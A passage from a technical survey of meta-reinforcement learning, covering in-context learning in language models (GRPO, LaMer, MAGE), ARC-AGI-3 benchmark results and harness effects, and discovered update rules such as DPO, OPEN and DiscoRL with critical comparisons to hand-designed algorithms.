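| All 2,000 transitions | 383 KiB |
| Transition probabilities and rewards for each state | 4.8 KiB |
| The compressed form | 2.5 KiB |

Most of the memory saving comes from dropping the raw history. The new compression then halves what is left, and it can save more if small errors are acceptable. On a task that allowed no exact compression, accepting an error of 0.01 reduced memory by 88.7% compared with storing the averages.

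With fewer tokens than the minimum, the best achievable error shrinks roughly as $\gamma^m$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $m$ is the number of tokens. Reducing $\gamma^m$ to about 0.015 takes 40 tokens when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 420 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so tasks in which distant rewards matter need a much longer context.

The result assumes a fixed policy and a limited number of states, all of which the agent has visited. Averages are enough to evaluate a policy, but an agent that explores while learning to act also needs to know how many observations each average is based on. UCB1's bonus, for instance, depends on these counts, which the compressed context no longer contains.

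## 2020 to 2026: language models that improve across attempts

### In-context learning as a by-product

Researchers trained AD, DPT and AdA to learn in context. GPT-3, a language model, acquired a similar ability although its training did not aim for this. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it only to predict the next token of ordinary text. If a prompt listed a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, the model could continue with the French translation, while its weights stayed the same. Brown and colleagues described this in terms of meta-learning, with gradient descent on the training text as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, which runs while the network processes a single sequence.

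The Bayesian argument from the section on RL² may explain why this happens. Every document has features that aren't given in advance, such as its subject or the rule behind a list. To predict the next token well, the model has to infer them from the text so far, just as predicting the 0.9/0.1 bandit requires inferring which arm is good. Brown and colleagues left open how much of this is learning. A model that translates after three examples may only have recognised a task that was common in its training text.

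The examples in such a prompt are also correct answers, whereas an RL agent has to learn from its own mistakes. Small language models are poor at this without further training. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tested Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Given three separate attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 12.9% of the puzzles at least once. When it wrote a reflection on each failure and its next prompt included that reflection, it solved 12.1%.

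### GRPO

Developers now usually follow the training on text with a stage of reinforcement learning. For a maths question, each token the model writes is an action, the whole answer is an episode, and the reward might be 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of $n$ answers to the same question and compares their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

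$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. The update maximises PPO's clipped objective, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the initial model.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so rare successes get more weight. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, the problem that AdA's curriculum reduces. The group's mean is the baseline, so GRPO doesn't need a critic.

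People designed every part of GRPO, including the comparison within a group, the division by the standard deviation, the clipping and the penalty. Its rule for updating the model's weights stays the same throughout training. If training produces a learned learning algorithm, that algorithm has to run in the model's activations, as in RL².

### Is ordinary RL already RL²?

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) makes the case that such an algorithm is the normal result. (Conjecture is a company that works on AI safety.) The post gives four conditions for RL² to emerge:

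1. The agent's observations correlate with reward.
2. They also correlate with its past actions.
3. The agent has a memory that persists over time.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

According to Conjecture, nearly all RL training meets these conditions. Even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, and an agent without internal memory can sometimes use its surroundings as memory.

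A language model that trains on one attempt per puzzle meets most of the conditions during that attempt. Its context contains its earlier moves and serves as its memory, and the puzzles vary. Whether it meets the first condition depends more on the task. A Sokoban board shows how many boxes are on their targets, but a maths problem may give no sign of success until the answer is finished and the episode is over. Between attempts, the first three conditions fail because the next attempt starts with an empty context.

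Whether an agent learns to improve across attempts therefore depends on what counts as an episode. Duan and colleagues trained RL² with an ordinary RL algorithm that treated several attempts as one long episode. The setup is much like that of a programming agent that runs its code, gets an error message and tries again before receiving its reward. Such an agent can learn to learn from errors. If each episode is a single attempt, training can still teach the agent to adapt within that attempt. But it never rewards a move that fails in one attempt and provides information for the next, and none of Conjecture's conditions covers this. The argument is right about adaptation within an episode, but it gives little reason to expect improvement from one episode to the next.

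### LaMer: reward over three attempts

Jiang and colleagues tested the difference directly. Their method, LaMer, gives the model a trial of up to three attempts at the same task, which ends early if one succeeds. It maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\,G_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\,G_2\right]$$

where $G_n$ is the return of attempt $n$, counting from 0. The usual discount factor applies to the steps within each attempt, and a second one, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, applies to whole attempts. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0$, only rewards in the same attempt count towards an action. With the usual setting of 0.6, a success on the second attempt is worth 60% of an immediate one, and a success on the third is worth 36%.

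After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection that identifies its mistakes and sets out a new plan. The next attempt's context contains the earlier moves and reflections, and everything the model learns about the task during a trial is in this text. Training also treats writing the reflection as an action and reinforces it according to the reward in the following attempt.

The table below compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest single-attempt method in the study, by the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. GiGPO is a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state, and LaMer uses it as its optimiser. In MineSweeper, the player has to open every safe cell of a grid without hitting a hidden mine. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. Both methods used the same number of attempts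 per update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another.

| Task | GiGPO, one | GiGPO, three | GiGPO with memory, three | LaMer, one | LaMer, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads plain GiGPO by 11.8 percentage points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) The column with memory, in which Jiang and colleagues gave the single-attempt agent its earlier moves and reflections, is the best test of Conjecture's argument. The added memory helped a little on two tasks and slightly hurt on the third, so the agent had not learned much about using earlier attempts.

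Each method did best on what it was trained for. On MineSweeper, GiGPO was ahead after one attempt. But if a success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, LaMer averages about 0.60 and GiGPO about 0.54. LaMer solved 40% of the boards it had failed at first on its second attempt, compared with 6% for GiGPO.

Some of this improvement may come from variety. A model that plays differently each time has more chances to succeed even if it learns nothing. Single-attempt training had made the model's play much more uniform, and LaMer kept more of the original variety. The content of the memory also matters. On Sokoban, a version trained with only the earlier moves in memory solved 34.8%, compared with 56.4% for one with only the reflections. Reflections alone also beat the full memory on the other two tasks, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused.

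The reflections are not always sound. In one MineSweeper example, the model recommends a cell because it isn't next to any opened cell, then points out that the same cell is next to an opened cell with a 2. When a reflection helps, the reason may therefore differ from the one stated in it.

The results with another model, Llama 3.1 8B, were less clear. LaMer solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, compared with 6.3% for GiGPO. But LaMer had already solved 17.6% on the first attempt, so most of its lead can't have come from learning between attempts.

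**Harder and unseen tasks.** Jiang and colleagues added boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. LaMer and single-attempt RL both did worse, but LaMer stayed ahead, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. The researchers also trained agents on four types of household task in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and tested them on two others. LaMer scored 81.0% on cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1% for single-attempt RL. On putting away two objects, LaMer scored 50.2% and single-attempt RL 36.0%. These gains are large, but the new tasks have a lot in common with the training tasks, which included heating an object and putting it away.

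### MAGE: only the last attempt counts

LaMer rewards success in any attempt, and earlier success more. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, rewarded improvement from one attempt to the next. If $R_n$ is the total reward of attempt $n$ and $R_0 = 0$, the rewards for three attempts add up to

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3$$

A poor first attempt is therefore not penalized if it leads to a better last one. This is the outer-loop objective with $K = 2$, the same idea as in E-RL². In the experiments, however, Yang and colleagues discounted later attempts by a factor of 0.6, so the terms cancel only partly and the first attempt's reward keeps a weight of 0.4.

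Yang and colleagues were particularly interested in games against opponents with fixed habits. The agent isn't told which opponent it faces and has to find that opponent's weaknesses over several games. Training used a mixture of opponents, which is a problem for methods that compare results within a group. If some games are against a random player and others against a strong one, a win mostly reflects which opponent the agent faced. MAGE therefore compares only games against the same opponent. When the researchers mixed opponents within a group, success at noughts and crosses fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

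The table gives success rates in per cent. The opponent in noughts and crosses looks ahead by simulating games. Kuhn Poker is a simple poker game played with a three-card deck.

| Method | Noughts and crosses | Kuhn Poker | Sokoban | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 41.4 | 65.6 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer | 60.2 | 59.4 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 67.2 | 65.6 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

In noughts and crosses, both multi-attempt methods clearly beat GiGPO, but MAGE's 7-point lead over LaMer is less certain. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test games per entry, and with so few games a lead of that size could easily be chance. Kuhn Poker is little help in comparing the methods, because the theoretical maximum is 65.6% and even prompting without training reached 64.8%.

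MAGE also played opponents it had not met in training. Against a much stronger noughts-and-crosses player, which is almost impossible to beat, its draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100%. Against a near-optimal poker player, it reached the theoretical maximum of 50.8%. But opponents this strong have few weaknesses to find, so these results mainly show that the agent learned to defend itself.

The success rates count a task as solved if any attempt so far has solved it, so they can't go down. On Webshop, MAGE's rate rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt, two more attempts than it had in training, though some fifth attempts may have failed. Surprisingly, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Webshop here, whereas it did 14 points better in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Both groups used Qwen3-4B, but Yang and colleagues let it reason at length before acting, and such differences in set-up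 seem to matter as much as the choice of objective.

### ARC-AGI-3

All these agents practised on the same kinds of task they were tested on. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to measure learning without such practice. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player could learn in the earlier ones.

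The scoring depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so an AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Later levels count for more. As the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. When the Foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one.

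At the release in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. This is little better than the score of about 0.27% that an agent would get by finishing only the first of five levels in every game, using five times as many actions as a human.

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to what the model can keep from one move to the next. On the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and shorten long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work.

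With this second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best standard result. The runs were also cheaper. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI had seen a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled when it kept its reasoning and shortened its history in this way.

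Memory explains only part of the progress. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so most of that difference must come from the model. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

The newest figures are December results reported in a news article, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The article lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With their makers' own features, GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly scored 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%.

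### Different routes to the same score

A model might get a high score by exploring each game, working out its rules and storing them in its context. This would be in-context RL, as in LaMer, but other mechanisms can also produce high scores.

A developer could train a model on millions of similar, automatically generated games until few of the test games are really new. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or its colour code. To make such training harder, the designers gave the private test games different mechanics from the public ones. Their official ranking also excludes systems built for the benchmark, but outsiders can't easily check what a company's training data contained.

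People can also supply the strategy. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Other systems store what they learn outside the context. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2025 preview of the benchmark, a convolutional network that used reinforcement learning, scored 12.58%, though on different games from the final benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that can have a program written to simulate the game and then use that program to plan. Its reported score is 100%, but only on the public games. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against the game.

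Scores may also depend on how well a model handles images and spatial reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the games in short strings of text. Humans needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. The text versions match the originals only roughly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial.

Comparing the two harnesses comes closer to isolating a mechanism, because the memory changes while the model stays the same. Astra's notes on the standard harness can be read, and they record rules, positions and plans in shorthand. This is good evidence that Astra builds up knowledge of a game as it plays. It doesn't show whether Astra learned to do this from training that rewarded improvement across attempts, from practice on similar games, or as a by-product of other training. The reasoning behind its 99.9% score is harder to study,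 since OpenAI's system hides it even from ARC Prize.

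## 2022 to 2026: discovered update rules against hand-designed ones

An agent trained by a discovered update rule stores what it learns in its weights, unlike a language model that works out a game in its context. By 2020, agents trained with one such rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), could play Atari, but overall they scored below agents trained with the hand-designed A2C. Later projects tried to close the gap by narrowing the search, choosing better training tasks, learning the optimiser, and using far more computation.

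### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In 2022, Lu, Kuba and colleagues, in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched only within Mirror Learning, a family of algorithms that share one template and one convergence proof. Let $u$ again be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithms they considered maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u\hat A - f(u,\hat A)\right]$$

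where $f$ is a penalty for changing the policy. The proof requires $f$ to meet the conditions given earlier for LPO's penalty. If every update maximises the objective exactly, the return never falls from one update to the next and converges to the optimum.

PPO belongs to this family. Its penalty cancels any gain from moving outside the clipping range. With an advantage of 1 and $u = 1.3$, the penalty is 0.1, so the objective stays at 1.2. Real agents estimate the objective from samples and take only a few gradient steps, so the guarantee applies to an idealised version of each algorithm. Because the guarantee also covers PPO, it can't establish which penalty works best in practice.

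Lu and colleagues used a small network to compute the penalty and evolved its weights according to the final return of the agents it trained. When they started from random weights and trained on five simulated robots, the resulting penalty resembled PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages, and its agents did much worse than those trained with the final version, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO). For LPO, they started the network close to PPO's penalty and trained it on a single robot, the four-legged Ant.

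Lu and colleagues then plotted LPO's penalty, identified the two features that seemed to matter most, and wrote a formula that reproduces them:

$$f(u,\hat A) = \begin{cases}\max\left(0,\ (u-1)\hat A - 2\tanh\frac{(u-1)\hat A}{2}\right) & \hat A \ge 0\\[4pt] \max\left(0,\ \hat A\log u - 0.6\tanh\frac{\hat A\log u}{0.6}\right) & \hat A < 0\end{cases}$$

Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO) takes two lines of code to add to PPO. Let $u$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For actions with a positive advantage, the slope of PPO's objective drops to zero at $u=1.2$, whereas the slope of DPO's objective falls gradually. With an advantage of 1, DPO's slope is 0.99 at $u=1.2$ and 0.79 at $u=2$. With an advantage of 3, it starts at 3 and falls to 0.54 at $u=2$. The slope therefore falls fastest for the actions with the highest estimated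 advantages, which may come from errors in the critic.

When an action's advantage is negative, DPO pushes the action's probability back up if it falls too far, a feature known as rollback. For an action with an old probability of 0.5 and an advantage of −1, PPO stops pushing the probability down once it reaches 0.4. DPO keeps pushing it down to about 0.28, but reverses the push if it falls further. This keeps the agent trying actions that currently look poor. On Ant, the policies trained with LPO and DPO stayed more random than PPO's, even without an added reward for randomness.

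LPO and DPO both beat PPO on most of eight simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. They also did better on MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Both sets of tests used settings chosen for PPO, which makes the result more convincing. However, Lu and colleagues warn that LPO may have adapted to details of one PPO implementation, which was designed for speed rather than for learning from little data.

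### GROOVE: choosing the training tasks

LPO could transfer after training on one robot partly because it started from PPO. LPG starts from random weights, so it depends more on its training tasks. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues trained LPG on random sets of grid-world levels, varying the number of levels in each set (*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, 2023). The rules trained on more levels did better on MinAtar, and the trend was statistically significant overall and on three of the four games. The original LPG experiments had suggested the same, but they compared only three sets of environments, which differed in the type of environment as well as the number.

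Adding random levels is inefficient, because many are trivial or impossible and few require much exploration. Jackson and colleagues' method, GROOVE, instead searches for levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would favour impossible ones, which have zero regret.

Since the best possible return is usually unknown, GROOVE trains a second agent on the same level with a hand-designed algorithm such as A2C and compares the two:

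$$\text{regret} \approx V_{\text{A2C}} - V_{\text{learned rule}}$$

If the A2C agent ends with a return of 0.9 and the agent trained with the learned rule ends with 0.3, the level scores 0.6, and GROOVE keeps it for further training. A level scores zero if both agents master it or if neither can solve it. The estimate therefore directs training to levels where the learned rule lags behind A2C, but gives no priority to levels that only a better rule could solve.

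After meta-training only on grid worlds, GROOVE's rule clearly outperformed LPG's on Atari. LPG had not beaten A2C, so this result doesn't establish whether GROOVE would. Jackson and colleagues also reduced meta-training to three hours on one graphics card, compared with 24 hours on a 16-core TPU for the original LPG.

### OPEN: learning the optimiser

LPG and LPO still use a hand-designed optimiser. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a learned one, OPEN, designed for three difficulties in RL: the training data change as the policy changes, networks gradually lose the ability to learn new things, and agents have to explore.

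For each weight $i$ of the policy network, OPEN outputs three numbers, $m_i$, $e_i$ and $\delta_i$, which give the step

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_1 m_i\,e^{\alpha_2 e_i} + \alpha_3\,\delta_i\,\varepsilon$$

The small constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ keep training stable. The exponential allows both very large and very small steps, and $\delta_i$ controls how much random noise $\varepsilon$ to add. OPEN subtracts the average step over all weights from each $\Delta_i$, then subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. Evolution trains the optimiser on the final return alone.

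The noise can also help with lost plasticity. If a neuron outputs zero for every input, its incoming weights have zero gradient, so gradient descent can't revive it, but a random change might. Removing the input that measures each neuron's inactivity greatly reduced returns and increased the number of inactive neurons. In Deep Sea, a task that tests exploration, the noise improved results in large environments and slightly worsened them in small ones.

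OPEN beat all the other optimisers on three MinAtar games when it trained on each game separately. When it trained on four games at once, it was the only learned optimiser with a higher average score than Adam. This average uses scores divided by Adam's, so a game like Asterix, where OPEN was far ahead, has a large effect on it.

The most informative test used Craftax-Classic, a survival game very different from the grid worlds on which one version of OPEN had trained. OPEN did much better than Adam tuned on those same grid worlds, but slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic itself, so in this test it saved most of the work of tuning. OPEN also needs little compute, roughly a month on one graphics card. But because of the compute needed to repeat it, Goldie and colleagues trained each optimiser only once in their main experiments, so it is unclear how much the results depend on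 luck.

### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, returned to LPG's aim of learning most of the update rule and pursued it on a much larger scale. As in LPG, the agents make some predictions that have no preset meaning, and the learned rule decides what they should predict. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) call the network that computes the rule the meta-network. It reads the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for both the policy and the predictions. In outline, the agent reduces the loss

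$$L(\theta) = D\big(\hat\pi,\ \pi_\theta(s)\big) + D\big(\hat y,\ y_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $\hat\pi$ and $\hat y$ are the targets, $y_\theta(s)$ is the prediction, and $D$ measures how far an output is from its target. LPG's network outputs one number that makes the chosen action more or less likely, whereas DiscoRL's outputs the desired probabilities of the actions.

People still designed part of the agent. Unlike LPG's agents, it also has an ordinary action-value estimate, trained on a temporal-difference error. Luo (2026) explains in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that this estimate is a set of 601 probabilities over a fixed scale, from which code calculates a single value.

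The meta-network also has a memory that lasts the agent's whole lifetime and changes at every update. DiscoRL therefore combines two kinds of learning that this field often treats separately. The agent's weights store what it learns about a task, and the meta-network's activations record how training is going.

Discovery starts with a random meta-network, so the agents learn nothing useful from it at first. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. The outer loop measures how well the agents perform after their updates and uses the meta-gradient to improve the update rule.

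In the corridor, suppose the robot goes right from cell 3 with probability 0.5, and the meta-network sets a target of 0.6. An update that closes a tenth of the gap raises the probability to 0.51. If the robot always goes right afterwards, its return is 0.9 when it first moves right and 0.729 when it first moves left. Raising the probability by a small amount therefore increases the expected return by 0.171 times that amount. The probability changes by only a tenth of any change in the target, so the derivative of the expected return with respect to the target is 0.0171. Because this derivative is positive, the outer loop adjusts the meta-network to set a higher target for similar inputs. DiscoRL combines such signals from many agents and environments.

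Differentiating through the agents' updates takes a lot of memory, as it did for LPG. Oh and colleagues reduced this by recomputing some intermediate results when needed, storing numbers at lower precision and moving parameters out of the processors' memory. Even so, the larger of their two rules took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). That is 122,880 core-hours, 320 times as many as LPG used, and on newer chips.

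### What Disco57 and Disco103 learned

The smaller rule, Disco57, trained on 57 Atari games. It reached its best performance after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Disco103 also trained on the 16 ProcGen games, whose levels are randomly generated, and the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, which take place in 3D worlds.

| Rule | Environments used for discovery | Unseen environments used for testing |
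|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | Atari | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

Crafter is a survival game, and NetHack is a dungeon game with text graphics. In all the tests, the update rule stays fixed while a new agent learns the task from scratch, so a task is "unseen" if it played no part in discovering the rule.

Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several difficult benchmarks. It performed well in environments with very different observations and actions from those used for discovery, and it could train agents with far more parameters and data. It also performed better as the training environments increased in number, diversity and complexity.

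Disco103's success on Atari and ProcGen is weaker evidence of generality, because researchers used those games to discover the rule. Hand-designed algorithms can have a similar advantage, since researchers also develop them on Atari. Hessel and colleagues, for example, tuned Rainbow on the same 57 games. Results in unseen environments are better evidence. In particular, a rule discovered using only Atari could still train agents in ProcGen and the 3D worlds of DMLab-30.

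Oh and colleagues also found that the free predictions contained information about important events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice of actions is. A normal value function adds all future rewards together and doesn't predict entropy, so the rule uses information that standard methods don't train an agent to predict. Luo points out that this analysis used Disco57, so the predictions in Disco103 may differ.

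### Disco103 with small networks and small tasks

Other researchers have been able to test Disco103 because its code and weights were released. In November 2026, Gaspard, an independent researcher, compared it with DQN on six tasks. The table gives mean returns for five agents per method, with standard deviations. The untrained rule is a meta-network with random weights.

| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
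|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 ± 1 | −97 ± 3 | −82 ± 3 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 ± 11 | 94 ± 25 | 188 ± 74 |
| Breakout | 1.4 ± 0.1 | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 9.2 ± 1.1 |
| Space Invaders | 150 ± 6 | 220 ± 57 | 297 ± 46 |
| Q*bert | 161 ± 10 | 874 ± 467 | 409 ± 116 |
| Seaquest | 75 ± 3 | 441 ± 94 | 389 ± 185 |

DQN led on four of the six tasks. Disco103's lead on Seaquest is well within the variation between agents, and even its lead on Q*bert is uncertain with only five agents.

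Its failure on Breakout is surprising because Breakout was one of the games used to discover the rule. But the agents were very different from those in DiscoRL's published Atari tests, which used large convolutional networks, screen images and 200 million steps. Gaspard's agents had two layers of 64 units, received the console's 128 bytes of memory as input, and trained for 4 million steps. At test time, DQN took the action with the highest estimate, while Disco103's agents still sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, which may have reduced their reward. The results don't contradict the original tests, but they show that a rule can work well for training one kind of agent on a game and poorly for another.

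Gaspard also used DiscoRL's method to discover a new rule, GREMLIN, from 16 games in which random neural networks determined the rewards and the effects of actions. GREMLIN was trained for 225 million steps, compared with billions for DiscoRL. It improved on the untrained rule in all 26 games tested, but trailed DQN on all six human-designed tasks and Disco103 on five of them. Random games can provide useful training for an update rule, though this single experiment doesn't show whether they could produce a competitive one.

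Luo tested Disco103 on small tasks that each isolate a particular difficulty, with mixed results. In CatchStream, where the agent keeps catching a bouncing ball and the episode never ends, Disco103 scored 0.94 out of a possible 1 and DQN scored 0.77. On Tracking, another continuing task, DQN scored 0.96 and Disco103 scored 0.73. In Deep Sea, the greatest depth at which most runs succeeded was the same for Disco103, DQN and A2C, and lower for PPO.

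Disco103 was robust to changes in the size of rewards, which DQN had handled by clipping them. In Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, it scored at least 0.8 at every scale Luo tried, from a thousandth of the original rewards to a thousand times them. When he reset the rule's memory to zero after every update, it still worked with large rewards but no longer with small ones. A2C scored almost nothing when the rewards were a thousand times larger. A hand-designed method of rescaling rewards raised that score to 0.996, but didn't help with very small rewards.

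A memory from the wrong reward scale can also make the rule perform worse. Luo gave new agents a memory from training with rewards a million times larger than their own. They scored 0.53 when the memory could change afterwards, but only 0.02 when he restored the old memory after every update. With a memory from the right reward scale, they scored about 0.9 either way.

### When other agents are learning too

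DiscoRL's training environments did not include a partner that learns. With such a partner, the best action can change as the partner learns. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several agents. In three simple games, agents trained with an unmodified Disco103 earned less reward during training than MAPPO's agents in all 24 paired runs.

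A team's improvement doesn't show that each member has improved. Let $J(F,P)$ be the return when agent $F$ plays with partner $P$, and let the subscripts 0 and $T$ mark the policies before and after training. In a short experiment where two agents had to move to separate goals, Disco103 achieved

$$J(F_T,P_T) - J(F_0,P_0) = 1.066,\qquad J(F_T,P_0) - J(F_0,P_0) = -0.119$$

The pair improved greatly, but when Luo and Li put the trained agent back with its original, untrained partner, the agent did worse than before training. The improvement came from the partner's learning and from habits that worked only between the two. This can happen with hand-designed rules too. In a task where agents shelter each other from the wind, teams trained with MAPPO gained 1.46, but their agents gained only 0.25 with unfamiliar partners. Teams trained with Disco103 gained 1.45, and their agents gained 0.80 with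 unfamiliar partners.

The largest difference was in Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but averaged only 3.0 with ten unfamiliar partners, compared with 10.0 for Disco103. MAPPO's agents had learned fixed routines, and they and the unfamiliar partners blocked each other 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103.

Training lowered MAPPO's score with unfamiliar partners by 9.8 points. The change for Disco103 was 6.4 points better, which implies that its score also fell, by about 3.4 points. Disco103's advantage here therefore doesn't mean that training made its agents good teammates. Some of the partners were competent cooks, and an untrained agent apparently interfered with them less than a trained one did.

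A rule can also train against learning opponents from the start. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for games like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where simple learners often end up betraying each other although both would gain from cooperating. Its rule, DUOS, updates an agent after every match using only the agent's own experience. Meta-training rewards DUOS for the agent's returns over up to 100 matches, so it can earn more reward by influencing what the opponent learns. DUOS had the best average score in tournaments against earlier methods, some of which could inspect the opponent's policy. The games were very small, mostly with two actions per player, so this is a much narrower achievement than a rule for both Atari and NetHack.

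### What "better than hand-designed" covers

Training length matters when comparing Disco103 with hand-designed rules. During discovery, each agent trained for 20 to 200 million steps. The outer loop therefore favoured rules that suit long training, which may be partly why Disco103 did poorly in Gaspard's much shorter runs. On the task with separate goals, Luo and Li found that Disco103's team return was 1.10 below MAPPO's after 131,000 steps but 0.09 above it after a million.

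Even then, the ranking depended on the measure. Disco103's teams got all agents to their goals in 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO. Agents also earned return for getting closer to their goals, so they could score well without reaching them.

Baseline settings can also reverse a result. Luo swapped the effects of the controls in Catch partway through training and measured how well agents recovered. Disco103 led DQN by 0.52, but DQN's replay memory still held a lot of experience from before the swap. When Luo gave both methods the same memory capacity, DQN led by 0.09. When Luo also cleared the old experience at the swap, DQN's lead grew to 0.32.

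LPO and DPO outperformed PPO on most of the simulated robots and miniature games in their tests, even with PPO's settings. The evidence also indicates that DiscoRL can match or beat strong hand-designed algorithms when it trains large networks for a long time on single-agent games, including some that weren't used to discover it. Outside tests of DiscoRL used smaller networks, shorter training or several learning agents, so they limit how far this result extends but don't independently confirm it.

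None of these comparisons includes the compute used for discovery. Using 122,880 core-hours to discover a rule for a single task would be hard to justify when PPO and DQN are freely available. But Google DeepMind has already done the discovery and released the rule, so other researchers need compute only to train their own agents.

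## 2021 to 2026: searching over programs for learning algorithms

The update rules in LPG and DiscoRL are neural networks, which are hard to read. Lu and colleagues derived their readable rule, DPO, from a trained network. Researchers can also search for formulas or code directly. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues did this in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) for the loss function of agents that learn action values.

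### Evolving a loss function

In their search, a program is a graph of up to 20 operations that turns one transition into a loss. Its inputs are the state, action, reward, next state and discount factor. The operations include subtraction, the maximum of a list, and networks that turn a state into a list of action values. The rest of the agent works like DQN and stays fixed. The search repeats four steps:

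1. Draw 25 programs at random from a population of 300 and pick the one with the highest score.
2. Replace one of its operations with a random one.
3. Train new agents with the resulting loss. The score is their average return over the whole of training, so losses that teach quickly score higher.
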